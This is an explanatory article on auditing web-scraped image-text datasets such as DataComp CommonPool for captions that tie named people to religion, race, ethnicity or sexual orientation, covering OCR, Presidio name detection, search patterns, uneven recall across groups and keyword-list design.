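# Searching web-scraped image-text datasets for the religion, race or sexual orientation of named people: how keyword audits work and what they miss

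## What is being searched, and why a name changes the matter

An image-text dataset is a collection of web images, each paired with text that appeared with it on the page. Developers use them to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and matching models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which scores how well a text fits a picture. The collections are far too big for anyone to read. *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) puts CLIP's training set at 400 million image-text pairs and Stable Diffusion's at two billion; ImageNet, a well-known older collection, has 1.2 million images. Some of the captions in these billions of pairs give a person's full name and state that the person is Muslim, Black or gay.

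A keyword audit looks for linked records, meaning records whose text both names a person and states a sensitive attribute of that person (religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation). The auditor runs software that detects names, searches the same text for words about those attributes, and reads the matches one by one. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports such an audit of DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion records, each containing an image address, its caption and any attached metadata. The audit confirmed 142 linked records in a random 0.1% of the dataset.

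### The making of CommonPool

Gadre and colleagues released CommonPool in April 2023 for a contest in filtering data. Participants filter the pool however they like, use fixed code to train a CLIP model on what remains, and compare the results on 38 tests. The makers therefore left most of the filtering to the participants.

The raw material came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that takes regular snapshots of the web. From every snapshot between 2014 and 2022, the makers extracted the addresses of images and their alternative text, the description a web page includes for people who cannot see the picture. This text became the caption, and names are likely to appear in it because a careful editor writing for a blind reader will say who is in the photograph.

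After removing duplicates, the makers had about 88 billion candidate pairs. They tried to download roughly 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion. One classifier discarded captions with obscene, sexually explicit or threatening language, and another discarded explicit pictures. Together they removed about 19% of the pairs. The makers also removed near-copies of images used in the contest's tests, then drew 12.8 billion records at random from what remained. None of these steps targets politely worded captions about someone's religion.

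The published dataset is a table of image addresses and captions, with some metadata. Anyone who wants the pictures runs a script that downloads each one from its original website, so pictures can become unavailable. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, and about a fifth of those failures came from a lack of permission to access the image. When a website withdraws a photograph, the caption about the person in it remains in every copy of the table.

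Website owners who later decide to restrict scraping face a similar problem. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, the file that lists what automated crawlers should not access on a site. But many sites only began to restrict AI scraping in 2023, after the last snapshot in CommonPool. According to Hong and colleagues, the download script does not check a site's current robots.txt, though it does obey tags on individual images. By the time of their audit, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including smaller subsets, 2.2 million times.

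CommonPool is the successor to LAION-5B, a set of about five billion pairs that the nonprofit LAION had released the year before; LAION-400M is an older and smaller set from the same organisation. Several of CommonPool's makers belonged to LAION. LAION-5B also draws on Common Crawl and also consists of links and captions, and CommonPool's makers acknowledge that the two overlap substantially. This matters because outsiders do not know which commercial models, if any, used CommonPool, whereas the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. A caption found in CommonPool may well have been in LAION-5B too, but only a search of LAION-5B can settle that for a given record. (LAION-5B itself went offline in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and returned in a cleaned version in August 2024.)

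CommonPool's datasheet, the document that describes the dataset's contents and intended uses, warns that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". As the main safeguard, CommonPool's makers ran a face detector over the images and published the position of each detected face so that the download script can blur it. Blurring is on by default, but users can switch it off, and the published positions also make it easy to extract the faces. The blurring applies only to images, so a caption that gives the person's name is left unchanged.

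### One caption through an audit

In an invented record, the caption is "Baker Odrick Pellswain, a Methodist, outside his shop in Tarnley", and the photograph shows a man beneath a sign reading "Pellswain & Daughters".

The auditor first collects all the available text. Optical character recognition (OCR) software reads text visible inside an image, so here it adds the words on the shop sign to those in the caption. The sign adds little to this record, but when the image is a photographed poster or a screenshot, it may contain the only text worth searching.

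The next step is named-entity recognition (NER), in which software marks the words in a text that name a person, place or organisation. It should mark "Odrick Pellswain" as a person and "Tarnley" as a place. Hong and colleagues used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal information, which combines NER with regular expressions.

A regular expression is a pattern that a program uses to find matching text. The pattern `\bmethodists?\b` matches "methodist" or "methodists" as a whole word, because each `\b` marks the edge of a word and the question mark makes the "s" optional. The software ignores capitalization, so the pattern matches the baker's caption. The software then flags the record because it has both a detected name and a listed word.

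An auditor then reads the caption and counts a linked record, because the word "Methodist" describes Odrick Pellswain. If the caption had read "Odrick Pellswain outside the Methodist chapel in Tarnley", the software would still have flagged it, but the auditor would have rejected it, because standing outside a chapel doesn't show that someone is Methodist.

Two numbers describe how well such a search works. Precision is the share of flagged records that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct records that the search flags. Suppose a dataset contains 80 linked records, and a search flags 50 records, of which 20 are linked. Its precision is 20/50, or 40%, and its recall is 20/80, or 25%. Reading the matches by hand removes the 30 false ones and brings precision close to 100%, but recall stays at 25% because nobody reads the 60 linked records the search missed. A real auditor also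 would not know the total of 80, which is needed to calculate recall.

CommonPool's face detector had a precision of about 76% and a recall of about 91% in its makers' own comparison, so roughly a quarter of its detections were wrong and it missed nearly one face in ten. Across CommonPool's billions of pictures, Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million faces.

### The attributes that the law singles out

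Hong and colleagues chose religion, race, ethnicity and sexual orientation because privacy laws already treat them as a special class. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists its special categories in *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*. The California Privacy Protection Agency publishes a list for consumers of those in California's privacy act, and the Oregon Department of Justice lists those in Oregon's act in its *Privacy Law FAQs for Consumers*. All three laws also cover health and genetic data. They compare as follows on the attributes that a caption is likely to state in a word or two.

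| Attribute | GDPR, Article 9 | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | listed | listed | listed |
| Religious beliefs | listed | listed | listed |
| Sexual orientation | listed | listed | listed |
| Trade union membership | listed | listed | not listed |
| Political opinions | listed | not listed | not listed |
| Citizenship or immigration status | not listed | listed | listed |
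| National origin | not listed | not listed | listed |
| Transgender or nonbinary status | not listed | not listed | listed |

The audit's categories are therefore the ones the laws share, and an auditor using Oregon's list would need more search words. (Hong and colleagues' summary of Article 9 includes information about children, which the article itself does not list. Oregon's law does list it, for children under 13.) The laws differ more over information that is already public. The GDPR covers it, with an exception for sensitive facts that people have "manifestly" made public themselves, while the American laws exclude much of it.

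### What the name adds

A reader of the caption "a gay man at a parade" learns about as much as a passer-by would have. The caption "Ivo Marrendale, a gay man, at the Tarnley parade" discloses a fact about an identifiable person, even if the picture is blurred or has disappeared from the web.

The first caption can still do harm because it comes with a photograph, and a face can identify someone too. The GDPR protects information about anyone "identified or identifiable", with or without a name. But identifying someone from a photograph takes a clear face and either an acquaintance or face-recognition software. If the caption includes a name, an ordinary text search is enough. Someone curious about Ivo Marrendale can search for his name and learn his orientation, and someone hostile to gay people can search for "gay" and get a list of names. It is uncomfortable that a keyword audit is itself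 a search of this second kind.

Hong and colleagues use two ideas from privacy scholarship to explain why a caption can raise privacy concerns even if it was already on the public web. One is practical obscurity: a fact can be open to everyone and still hard to find because it sits on one page among billions, and gathering the pages into a single table removes that protection. The other is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. A man who tells his local paper that he is gay has chosen an audience, and he would not necessarily accept the use of the same sentence as training data.

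A name does not always identify one person. Thousands of people may share a common name, and then readers must rely on the town, job or face to identify who is meant. The caption may also be false or attached to the wrong picture. A text audit cannot detect these errors, because it establishes only what a caption states about a named person, not whether the statement is true. Such a statement may be no less damaging to the person if it is false.

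### Whether trained models keep the link

A model can learn these links during training. CLIP learns by making its internal representation of each picture resemble that of its own caption more than those of other captions, and it can use any name in the caption to do so. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes personal data in language models as a link between a person, a property and a value (for example, Odrick Pellswain, religion, Methodist), which a model holds if someone can recover it by querying the model. Finding a linked record in the training data does not prove that a model will reveal it. However, researchers had extracted memorised text and images from models by 2023, and more recent work examines when this can happen and for whom.

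In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave four image generators the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages and compared the resulting faces with real photographs. The more famous the person, the closer the likeness tended to be (correlations of 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model). For the least famous tenth, the output was almost indistinguishable from what the generators produced for made-up names. With an unfamiliar name, a generator produces a plausible face from demographic cues in the name. This can mislead anyone testing for leaks, because a model that gets an obscure person's ethnicity right may only have inferred it from the surname.

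Models that answer in words also recognise famous people. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) found that three commercial language models recognised 93–99% of 995 widely viewed public figures. When a text left out the person's occupation, one of the models supplied the remembered one 17 percentage points more often than it did for invented names. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced public figures' faces in well-known photographs, and models still named the original person in up to 72.7% of responses. Recognition varies by model, and *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that the InternVL3.5 family fails to recognise most celebrities.

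For people who are not famous the evidence is thinner, and I would not read it as reassuring.

In *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP models from scratch on data that included 100 known people and left out another 100, then tried to tell the groups apart by querying the models with names alone. With one photograph per included person, they were right 92% of the time on one architecture (ResNet-50) and 68% on another (ViT-B/32), where guessing would give 50%. They consider the same test unreliable on CLIP models trained on LAION data, because nobody can say for certain who was left out of that data.

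Detecting a trace of a fact in a model is also much easier than extracting the fact. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a "favorite number" as a stand-in for private details. After 100 passes through the training data, a statistical test could rank a person's true number above someone else's about 70% of the time, but the model could almost never be made to produce it. By comparison, training on the whole unfiltered CommonPool in the DataComp contest takes one pass. But popular captions recur across the web, so a single pass can include the same caption more than once, and *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists duplication, rare wording, larger models and longer prompts as things that increase memorisation in language models.

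None of these experiments tested whether a model reveals a named person's religion, race or sexual orientation learned from a caption. A failed extraction also does not rule out a later successful one. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) showed that email addresses three language models had already memorised became easier to extract after further training on harmless facts, although that training did not include the addresses.

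## Finding names in captions and in text inside images

An audit looks for names in both the caption and the text that OCR extracts from the image. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix, because the audit drops any record without a detected name before searching it for words like "Methodist".

### Choosing a tool to read the pictures

Hong and colleagues needed an OCR tool for the roughly ten million images they could still download from their 12.8 million records. Published comparisons were of little help because most OCR tools are meant for documents or handwriting, while a web image may be a low-quality screenshot or a photograph of a shampoo bottle. So the auditors drew 100 random images from CommonPool, typed out all the legible text, and ran four open-source tools on the same images.

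| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR | 0.567 | 0.684 |
| EasyOCR | 0.442 | 0.469 |
| Tesseract | 0.184 | 0.177 |
| TrOCR | 0.049 | 0.078 |

Both scores count single words. PaddleOCR clearly performed best, but it still missed or misspelt nearly a third of the legible words, and more than four in ten of the words it produced were wrong.

The auditors scored the tools with a "bag of words" comparison, which checks whether the right words are present and ignores their order. Suppose an invented poster reads "Tarnley Pride Choir presents Ivo Marrendale", and a tool returns "Ivo Marrendaie Tarnley Pride Choir". Four of the five words returned are on the poster, so precision is 80%. The tool found four of the poster's six words, so recall is 67%.

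A more common measure, the character error rate, counts the single-character changes needed to turn the output into the correct text. It would penalize the jumbled order heavily and the misspelling "Marrendaie" very little. Hong and colleagues wanted a measure that penalized misspellings heavily and jumbled order very little, because the blocks of text in a screenshot or on a package often have no single correct order. A keyword search can find "gay" anywhere in the output, but it will miss the word if it is misspelled as "gey".

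This reasoning is convincing for keywords but less so for names. An NER model uses neighbouring words to identify names, so it needs "Ivo" next to "Marrendale" to return the full name. If an OCR tool reads a poster column by column and separates the two, the bag-of-words score stays the same but the full name is lost. Anyone repeating the comparison could also count the full names each tool returned intact, preferably using images chosen because they contain names, since 100 random images may include very few.

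To find a record that links a name to a keyword in an image's text, OCR software must read at least three words correctly: a first name, a surname and the keyword. Errors cluster in certain images. The software may read a crisp screenshot almost perfectly and a blurred photograph not at all, so the error rate for single words isn't enough to estimate how many records are missed.

### How Presidio detects a name

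Presidio is a collection of detectors, which Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* calls recognisers. Each recogniser looks for one or more types of personal information, and they don't all work the same way.

Presidio's pattern recognisers use regular expressions. For a credit card, the pattern matches a string of 12 to 19 digits, and a checksum (an arithmetic rule that valid card numbers satisfy) then removes most accidental matches. Names have no such pattern or checksum, so Presidio finds them with an NER model, which is trained on labelled text to recognise what names usually look like and where they usually appear in a sentence. According to Microsoft's *Customizing the NLP engine in Presidio Analyzer*, the tool comes with en_core_web_lg, a model from the open-source language-processing library spaCy, and users can substitute another.

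After the spaCy model marks the name and the town in the baker's caption ("Baker Odrick Pellswain, a Methodist, outside his shop in Tarnley"), Presidio converts the model's labels to its own, PERSON and LOCATION, and gives each a confidence score. It then runs its other recognisers on the same caption and returns a single list with the position, label and score of each match.

"Methodist" may be on that list too. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* defines Presidio's NRP label as "A person's Nationality, religious or political group". Microsoft's example of connecting an outside model maps that model's NORP label to NRP, so the quality of these detections also depends on the model.

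NRP can do only part of a keyword audit's work. Presidio's list has no label for race or sexual orientation. NRP also marks a word without connecting it to anyone, so "Methodist" would get the same label if the caption had said that Pellswain sells bread to the Methodist next door. An auditor therefore still needs a list of words and a person to read the matches.

#### Confidence scores and context words

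Presidio scores the strength of each detection, and nearby words can raise the score. Microsoft's *Leveraging context words* uses American zip codes as an example. The pattern matches essentially any five digits, including those in a price or part number, so the recogniser gives each match a score of only 0.01. If "zip" or "zipcode" appears near the digits, Presidio adds 0.35. The result, 0.36, is still below a preset minimum of 0.4 for matches with context, so Presidio raises it to 0.4. Presidio compares the dictionary form of each word, so a plural would also count.

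This works best when there is text around the match. A caption that contains only "Odrick Pellswain" gives no context, and neither does a name alone on a door sign.

The user decides which scores are high enough to keep. Microsoft sets the default threshold at 0, so Presidio returns even a match with a score of 0.01. This default is reasonable for an audit, because a person will read the final matches anyway and can't recover detections that have been discarded. But it also means the raw output contains many false matches. Microsoft warns that recognisers are likely to produce both false positives and false negatives, and advises testing each one on representative data before using it.

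### What the raw counts mean

Hong and colleagues ran Presidio (version 2.2.357) on the captions and on the text that PaddleOCR had extracted. These are some of the counts for their 12.8 million records:

| Presidio detected | In captions | In OCR text |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Addresses | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
| Dates and times | 500,000 | 880,000 |
| "Demographics" | 86,000 | 240,000 |

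The "demographics" row presumably comes from the NRP label, as nothing else on Presidio's list resembles it.

Presidio detected a person's name in one caption in ten and in the text of about a third of the pictures that could be downloaded. The second figure is hard to believe. Hong and colleagues warn that on inspection "many of these detections are false positives", and they describe Presidio labelling random strings of digits or letters as identity numbers and financial accounts. They do not break the errors down by type, but detections in OCR text are probably less reliable than those in captions. A misread word often looks like an unfamiliar surname, and much of the text in these pictures comes from stock-photo labels, product packaging and invoices, which contain few complete sentences for the model to work with.

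The raw counts show how much material an auditor has to sift, but they are a poor estimate of how many people the dataset names. Because 4.6 million flagged texts are too many to read by hand, the auditor has to run the keyword search first.

The counts also leave out names that Presidio missed. Language is one likely cause. Presidio uses one main NER model per language and must be told which language a text is in, and Hong and colleagues limited their reading to English. An English model may recognise a name in a Turkish or Polish caption, but it can't use most of the clues that the surrounding words would give a Turkish or Polish model.

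An alternative to NER is to search for names from a fixed list, as Hong and colleagues did for about 48,000 celebrities. This method misses people who aren't on a list, generally including those whom a linked record could harm most.

### The rule that a name has two words

To reduce noise, Hong and colleagues kept only detected names of exactly two words. They also removed cartoon characters such as Peter Pan and historical figures such as George Washington, whose names have two words.

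The rule removes many useless detections. A single capitalised word that an NER model marks as a person may well be a brand, a town or a misread part of a logo, and a first name alone rarely identifies a particular person. A detection of six words is probably a headline.

But the rule also removes real people with full names. Presidio's definition of PERSON includes middle names and initials, so "Odrick J. Pellswain" is a correct detection that the rule removes. Many people in Indonesia and southern India use a single name. Spanish speakers commonly have two surnames, and many Vietnamese and Arabic names have three or more parts. These customs vary with ethnicity and religion, which are among the attributes the audit is meant to find. The rule will therefore tend to lose more linked records for some groups than for others. For example, a count of Hispanic people in the dataset would be too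 low because of the rule.

Errors by the NER model make this worse. In the baker's caption, "Baker" comes directly before the name and is capitalized because it starts the sentence, so a model could easily mark "Baker Odrick Pellswain" as the person. A human reader would still understand who is meant, but the record is lost because the detected name has three words. The record is also lost if the model marks only "Pellswain".

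An auditor could avoid most of the loss by running the keyword search first, on every record with a detected name, and checking the name's length only when reading the matches. Hong and colleagues applied the length rule before the keyword search, when there were still millions of names to deal with. Some of the extra matches would be brands and towns, which a reader can reject in a second or two. If there are still too many matches, a looser rule (two to five words, with initials allowed) would keep most full names. The auditor could also read a few hundred of the names discarded by the strict rule to estimate how many real names it removes.

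### A measured test on pregnancy ultrasounds

Hong and colleagues tested their OCR tools but published no recall figure for name detection. The closest measurement on a similar dataset is in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, by Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026). They searched LAION-400M for pregnancy ultrasounds, then searched those images for names and other private details. Expectant parents often share these scans online, and a scan can show the patient's name, the hospital and the date.

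#### Finding the ultrasounds

Lohanimit and colleagues searched by the content of the pictures rather than by keyword. They used CLIP, which turns each picture into a list of numbers that is similar for pictures with similar content. These lists already existed for all of LAION-400M. They first compared every picture with 22 sample ultrasounds or with 100 descriptive sentences and kept the close matches. On a test set, this was right only 77% of the time with the sample pictures and 83% with the sentences, because the lists for photographs of babies and pregnant women were too similar to those for ultrasounds.

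They did better by training a classifier on the same lists of numbers. They collected 9,900 pictures, half of them pregnancy ultrasounds in all the forms people post, including bare scans, framed prints, party invitations and couples holding up a printout. The other half included other kinds of ultrasound, which are the hardest to tell apart from pregnancy ultrasounds. They repeatedly trained a model, looked at its mistakes and added more pictures like the ones it got wrong. The best of three classifiers, a support vector machine (a method that draws a boundary between two groups of points), was right 97% of the time. It wrongly accepted 1.4% of the other pictures and missed 4% of the pregnancy ultrasounds.

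The classifier picked out 1,364 images from the whole of LAION-400M. Deduplication software reduced these to 1,045, and manual inspection left 833 unique ultrasound images.

To look for pregnancy ultrasounds that the classifier had missed, Lohanimit and colleagues took a slice of one million pictures and inspected the 1,872 that it had rejected most narrowly. They found none. This is limited evidence that the classifier missed few, because it found only about three per million in the whole dataset. Even if it had missed as many as it found, the slice would have contained only a handful.

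#### Finding the names in them

Next they enlarged any picture with a side shorter than 200 pixels to four times its size, made rotated copies to catch slanting text, and extracted the text with Tesseract. The output was often garbled, so they gave it and the picture to LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes pictures as input), and instructed it to correct the text. They then used Presidio to search the corrected text for names, places, dates and phone numbers.

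It reported 677 items in the 833 images, including 228 names. At least one item appeared in 191 images, and 18 images had all four types. Baby shower invitations were among the richest sources, since an invitation has to include names, a place and a date.

To check these numbers, two of the researchers went through 200 randomly chosen images and agreed on a list of what they contained. Name detection had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.35. About four in ten reported names were therefore wrong, and the method missed about two thirds of the real ones, including some as common as "Jessica". Recall was much higher for dates (0.60), places (0.67) and phone numbers (0.70). The scoring was generous, since a detection counted as correct if it was at most one letter off or more than 70% similar to the true text.

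#### Why captions may be different

The recall of 0.35, which would be alarming for a keyword audit, covers every step from picture to name, and Presidio performs only the last one. A name could be lost earlier because the picture was too small, Tesseract misread it, or LLaVA-NeXT replaced a rare name with a more familiar word. Captions skip these steps because someone typed them, so the names in them are usually spelled correctly.

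The OCR tool, Tesseract, was also weak for this purpose. It read 18% of the words in the CommonPool images correctly, while PaddleOCR read 68%. The correction step must have made up some of that difference, but nobody has measured how much.

Many captions are at least fragments of a sentence, like "Odrick Pellswain outside his shop", and the surrounding words help an NER model recognize the name. In text inside an image, such as an invitation or a scan, a name often stands alone in decorative lettering or in a corner of the screen, and it may be a first name only.

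Finally, the sample of 200 images was small. At the average rate for all 833, it would yield about 55 reported names, so sampling error alone means the true precision could be anywhere from about a half to three quarters.

Recall is therefore probably well above 0.35 for captions. The ultrasound figure is a more relevant warning for text inside CommonPool's images, because the steps were broadly the same. Nothing in either project suggests that recall for that text is close to 100%.

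### Whose names the software misses

Average recall can hide large differences between groups. The most direct test, *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022), compared Presidio with commercial detectors from Amazon and Google. It used 32 messages from real customer-service chats, such as "My name is ...", and filled the gap in each with thousands of names in turn.

They assigned a first name to a racial or ethnic group if more than 75% of the people with that name had reported belonging to it. The first names came from American mortgage records and New York birth records. For the mortgage names they matched the groups by how common the names are, so that rarity could not explain a difference. They also tested the full names of members of the US Congress. Presidio missed the following percentages:

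| Names tested | Black | Hispanic | Asian and Pacific Islander | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage records, first matched set | 29.5 | 24.7 | – | 20.0 |
| Mortgage records, second matched set | – | – | 29.2 | 25.8 |
| New York children | 32.6 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 25.9 |
| Congress, full names | 9.5 | 9.4 | 11.7 | 7.7 |

The gap between Black and White names in the first row was statistically significant, although it was based on only 20 Black names. The gap between Asian and White names in the second row was not significant. Google's detector did far worse on the names in the second row, missing 51.2% of the Asian names and 18.6% of the White ones.

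Part of the problem is that some names are also ordinary words. Averaged over the three systems, the miss rate was 42% for first names with another meaning in English and 24% for the rest. Very short names like "Do" and "My" were especially hard. But neither length nor double meaning explains the whole gap. "Blessing", a Black name in the data, fared much worse than "Joy", an Asian one, and "Egypt" fared worse than "Georgia".

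The last row of the table matters most for an audit like the one of CommonPool, because the two-word rule keeps only full names. In that row, Presidio missed about one name in ten, and the differences between groups were not significant. This is fairly good news, but only 16 of the Congress names were Asian, and members of Congress are in the news so often that a model may recognize their names more easily than those of private citizens. Mansfield and colleagues also replaced Presidio's standard NER model with a transformer, a newer but slower kind of model, so an auditor who keeps the standard model can't count on the same results.

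Later work has found that name detection still fails unevenly. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, for example, tested detectors on personal data from several continents.

*Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) reports that in 28% of 51,000 attempts, the software missed all the personal information in a text. For person names the figure was lower, between 7.4% and 23.0%. The paper suggests that developers neglect many parts of the world when they collect training data.

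In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or medical syndrome. The surname "Adomite", for instance, is one letter away from the mineral adamite. The researchers put each name into short texts that would make sense whether it referred to a person or a thing, then asked 12 language models to find the personal information.

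Nearly every system found popular American first names more than 95% of the time. On the lookalike names, GPT-5's recall fell from 97% to 72%, and the best large model, GPT-5-mini, reached 86%. Flair, a conventional NER model, scored 83%, so a language model is not always the better choice for an audit. Names resembling minerals were the hardest, and GPT-5 found only 12% of them. People struggled too, with 204 volunteers recognising about two thirds of a selection of names that language models often get wrong.

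Pham and colleagues chose these names and texts to be difficult, so the figures are weak evidence about an average caption. They also sorted the names by spelling, not ethnic origin. But the comparison group was the most popular names in the United States, and a name that is rare there and looks like an English word for something else will often come from another language. Captions, too, are short and often ambiguous. In "Adomite at the Tarnley museum", Adomite could be a visitor or an exhibit.

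If the software misses more Black names than White ones, the audit will undercount linked records about Black people, and a comparison of the groups' final counts will partly reflect the software's errors. The same problem arises with religion where names differ by religion.

### Better readers and detectors

The simplest improvement is to use a transformer model to detect people's names, as Mansfield and colleagues did. Microsoft's *spaCy/Stanza NLP engine* also suggests trying one, though it is slower.

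Newer systems use one model both to read the text inside pictures and to detect private information in it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, trained a vision-language model called Kosmos-2.5 to return only the private text in a picture and its position. For names, it reached an F1 score of 0.97. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are. Tesseract followed by a language model (Llama2-7B) reached 0.70 on the same pictures. The name detection in the ultrasound study had an F1 score of 0.45.

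The improvement is likely to be smaller on real web pictures. Chen and colleagues made the test pictures by printing invented names and numbers onto photographs in standard fonts, much as they had made the training pictures. The method they compared theirs with used an old language model and, again, Tesseract. An auditor would learn more from a comparison with PaddleOCR on ordinary web images.

Detectors for plain text are improving as well. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* describes one from October 2026.

 

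This 2026 paper reports that the new detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons when every detector was set to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. Those comparisons used the paper's own definitions of each type of information. With the test sets' original definitions, the new detector came first in 9 of 14. The detailed comparisons with GLiNER, a family of open detectors, cover information such as passport and tax numbers, so an auditor would have to test the new detector on names separately.

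An auditor can run several NER models together in Presidio, with one as the main engine and others, such as Flair, as additional recognisers. Keeping every name that any of them finds raises recall, because different models tend to miss different names. It also lets in more false names, but the keyword search removes most of those before anyone reads them.

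## Choosing the keywords and writing the search patterns

Once the software has marked the records that contain a name, the auditor searches them for words about religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. If "Methodist" isn't on the word list, the search won't return the caption about Odrick Pellswain for review, even if the software detected his name.

### What the CommonPool auditors disclosed

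Hong and colleagues took their religious terms from an Encyclopaedia Britannica list of religious populations, choosing the most popular religions and sects. Their example terms are African, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Latinx and Indian for race and ethnicity, and queer, lgbtq, homosexual, gay, lesbian and bisexual for sexual orientation. They searched with regular expressions, but their paper doesn't include the expressions, the full lists of terms or any examples of the religious terms.

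For race and ethnicity, the paper cites *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which lists 22 patterns. The CommonPool auditors can't have used exactly those patterns, because the list has nothing for "Hispanic" or "Indian" and includes "African" only as part of "African American". The only religious groups on the list are Christians, Jews and Muslims.

Dodge and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to know whether a filter for "bad" words had removed web pages about some groups more often than pages about others. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of CommonPool, reused their patterns to compare how often a quality filter kept captions that mention each group. An incomplete keyword list can be enough for such a comparison, because the captions it finds may still show which groups' captions the filter removes more often.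 But a search for people will miss anyone whose caption describes them only with words that aren't on the list.

The 2024 study was published with its search patterns and code. A reader can't tell from the 2025 paper alone whether the auditors searched for "Black" and "white", which sects they included, or whether "Latinx" stands for "Latino" and "Latina" as well. If the audit found nobody from a small faith, the sample may have contained no such captions, or the keyword list may have lacked a word for that faith. Another team running a similar search on LAION-5B couldn't tell whether a different count came from the dataset or from the choice of words.

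Publishing the list would carry little risk, since the words are in any dictionary. The auditors acknowledge that others could easily repeat their methods.

### Why one person's list is too short

People are surprisingly bad at listing the keywords for a subject. *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (King, Lam and Roberts, 2017) tested this with 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates at a highly selective college. King and colleagues told them about a set of 10,000 Twitter posts that contained the word "healthcare" and dated from around the US Supreme Court's decision on Obamacare, the 2010 health-insurance law. The participants had to list keywords that would pick out the posts about Obamacare and exclude the rest. They could read a sample of the posts but consult nothing else. King and colleagues repeated the experiment with posts about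 the Boston Marathon bombings.

No two participants wrote the same list. The median list had eight words for Obamacare and seven for the bombings. Together the participants produced 149 different words for Obamacare, and 66% of those words each appeared on only one person's list. For the bombings the figure was 59%.

Almost all the words were obviously relevant once someone had thought of them. King and colleagues attribute the difficulty of thinking of them to part-list cuing, a well-studied memory effect in which having a few items from a set in mind makes it harder to recall the rest, even though the person would recognise them at once. An auditor who has just written "gay, lesbian, bisexual" may struggle to think of "queer".

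The differences between lists also changed the results. King and colleagues used each participant's list to collect posts about the bombings and then scored how positive or negative the posts were. Some lists would have led a researcher to conclude that the public mood was extremely negative, and others that it was fairly positive. The choice of keywords could change an audit's results in a similar way, because people who write "homosexual" tend to write about different people, and on different websites, than people who write "queer".

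The experiment probably overstates the problem for religion, because an auditor can start from an encyclopaedia's list of religions. But that list uses standard names, so the auditor still has to think of variants such as "Moslem", "Shi'ite" and "LDS".

#### Adding words that nobody thought of

The easiest remedy is to have several people write lists separately, then merge them. Reference works help too. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) used thesauri and Wikipedia's lists of slurs and slang for *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, a collection of 527 million Reddit posts about race, sexuality and four other subjects. They then read samples of posts, added terms they had missed, and removed terms that were outdated or brought in too much noise. Their full lists are public.

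Reading samples of matches helps an auditor find words to remove from the list, but it reveals missing words only when they happen to appear alongside a listed one. The auditor should also read some records that contain a name but no listed word.

King and colleagues built software that suggests keywords. It starts with a set of documents already known to be relevant and a larger set that contains other relevant documents. The software trains classifiers to tell the two sets apart, then finds the documents in the larger set that the classifiers wrongly assign to the known set. These documents probably resemble the known ones, so the software ranks the words that are more common in them than in the rest of the larger set. A person then picks from the ranking, which only requires recognising good words, something people do well.

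To test it, King and colleagues deleted the hashtag #bostonbombings and the word "boston" from a set of posts and ran the software once, with no human help. Its top suggestions included "prayforboston", "fbi" and "victim", and vaguer words such as "video" and "made". In an audit, the linked records already confirmed would serve as the known documents. The CommonPool audit confirmed 142 records, compared with 5,909 known posts in the Boston test, so the classifiers would have much less to learn from.

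Language models can also suggest keywords, and researchers have tested this in other kinds of search. In *IterKey* (2025), models generated and refined keywords for answering factual questions, and this raised the recall of a standard keyword search by about 20%. The results depended on the model. *InfiniSearch* (2026), which used a model's keywords to search text collections as large as language models' training sets, reports that the model often produced many unspecific words unless the prompt limited their number. Several small models followed the requested format but produced keywords that didn't help the search.

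The task closest to an audit is the systematic review, in which researchers try to find every study on a question. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) compared queries written by language models with queries written by people. The models' queries mostly had higher precision and lower recall. Their recall was on average about 15% lower, compared with gaps of 35% and 60% in an earlier study. The models tested all date from 2024 or before, so current ones would probably do better.

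An auditor can combine a human list of keywords with a model's suggestions. A record needs to match only one word on the combined list, so including the suggestions can't lower recall. Including them adds false matches to read, but the auditor can drop any word that produces only false matches.

### Words that are hard to decide on

#### Black and white

In 2024, Hong and colleagues searched CommonPool's captions for "black" and "white", read samples of the matches, and found that they were overwhelmingly about clothing, so they left both words out of their analysis. That was sensible for comparing groups, but "Black" and "white" are among the most common words for race in English. A privacy audit that leaves them out will probably miss a large share of the captions that state someone's race.

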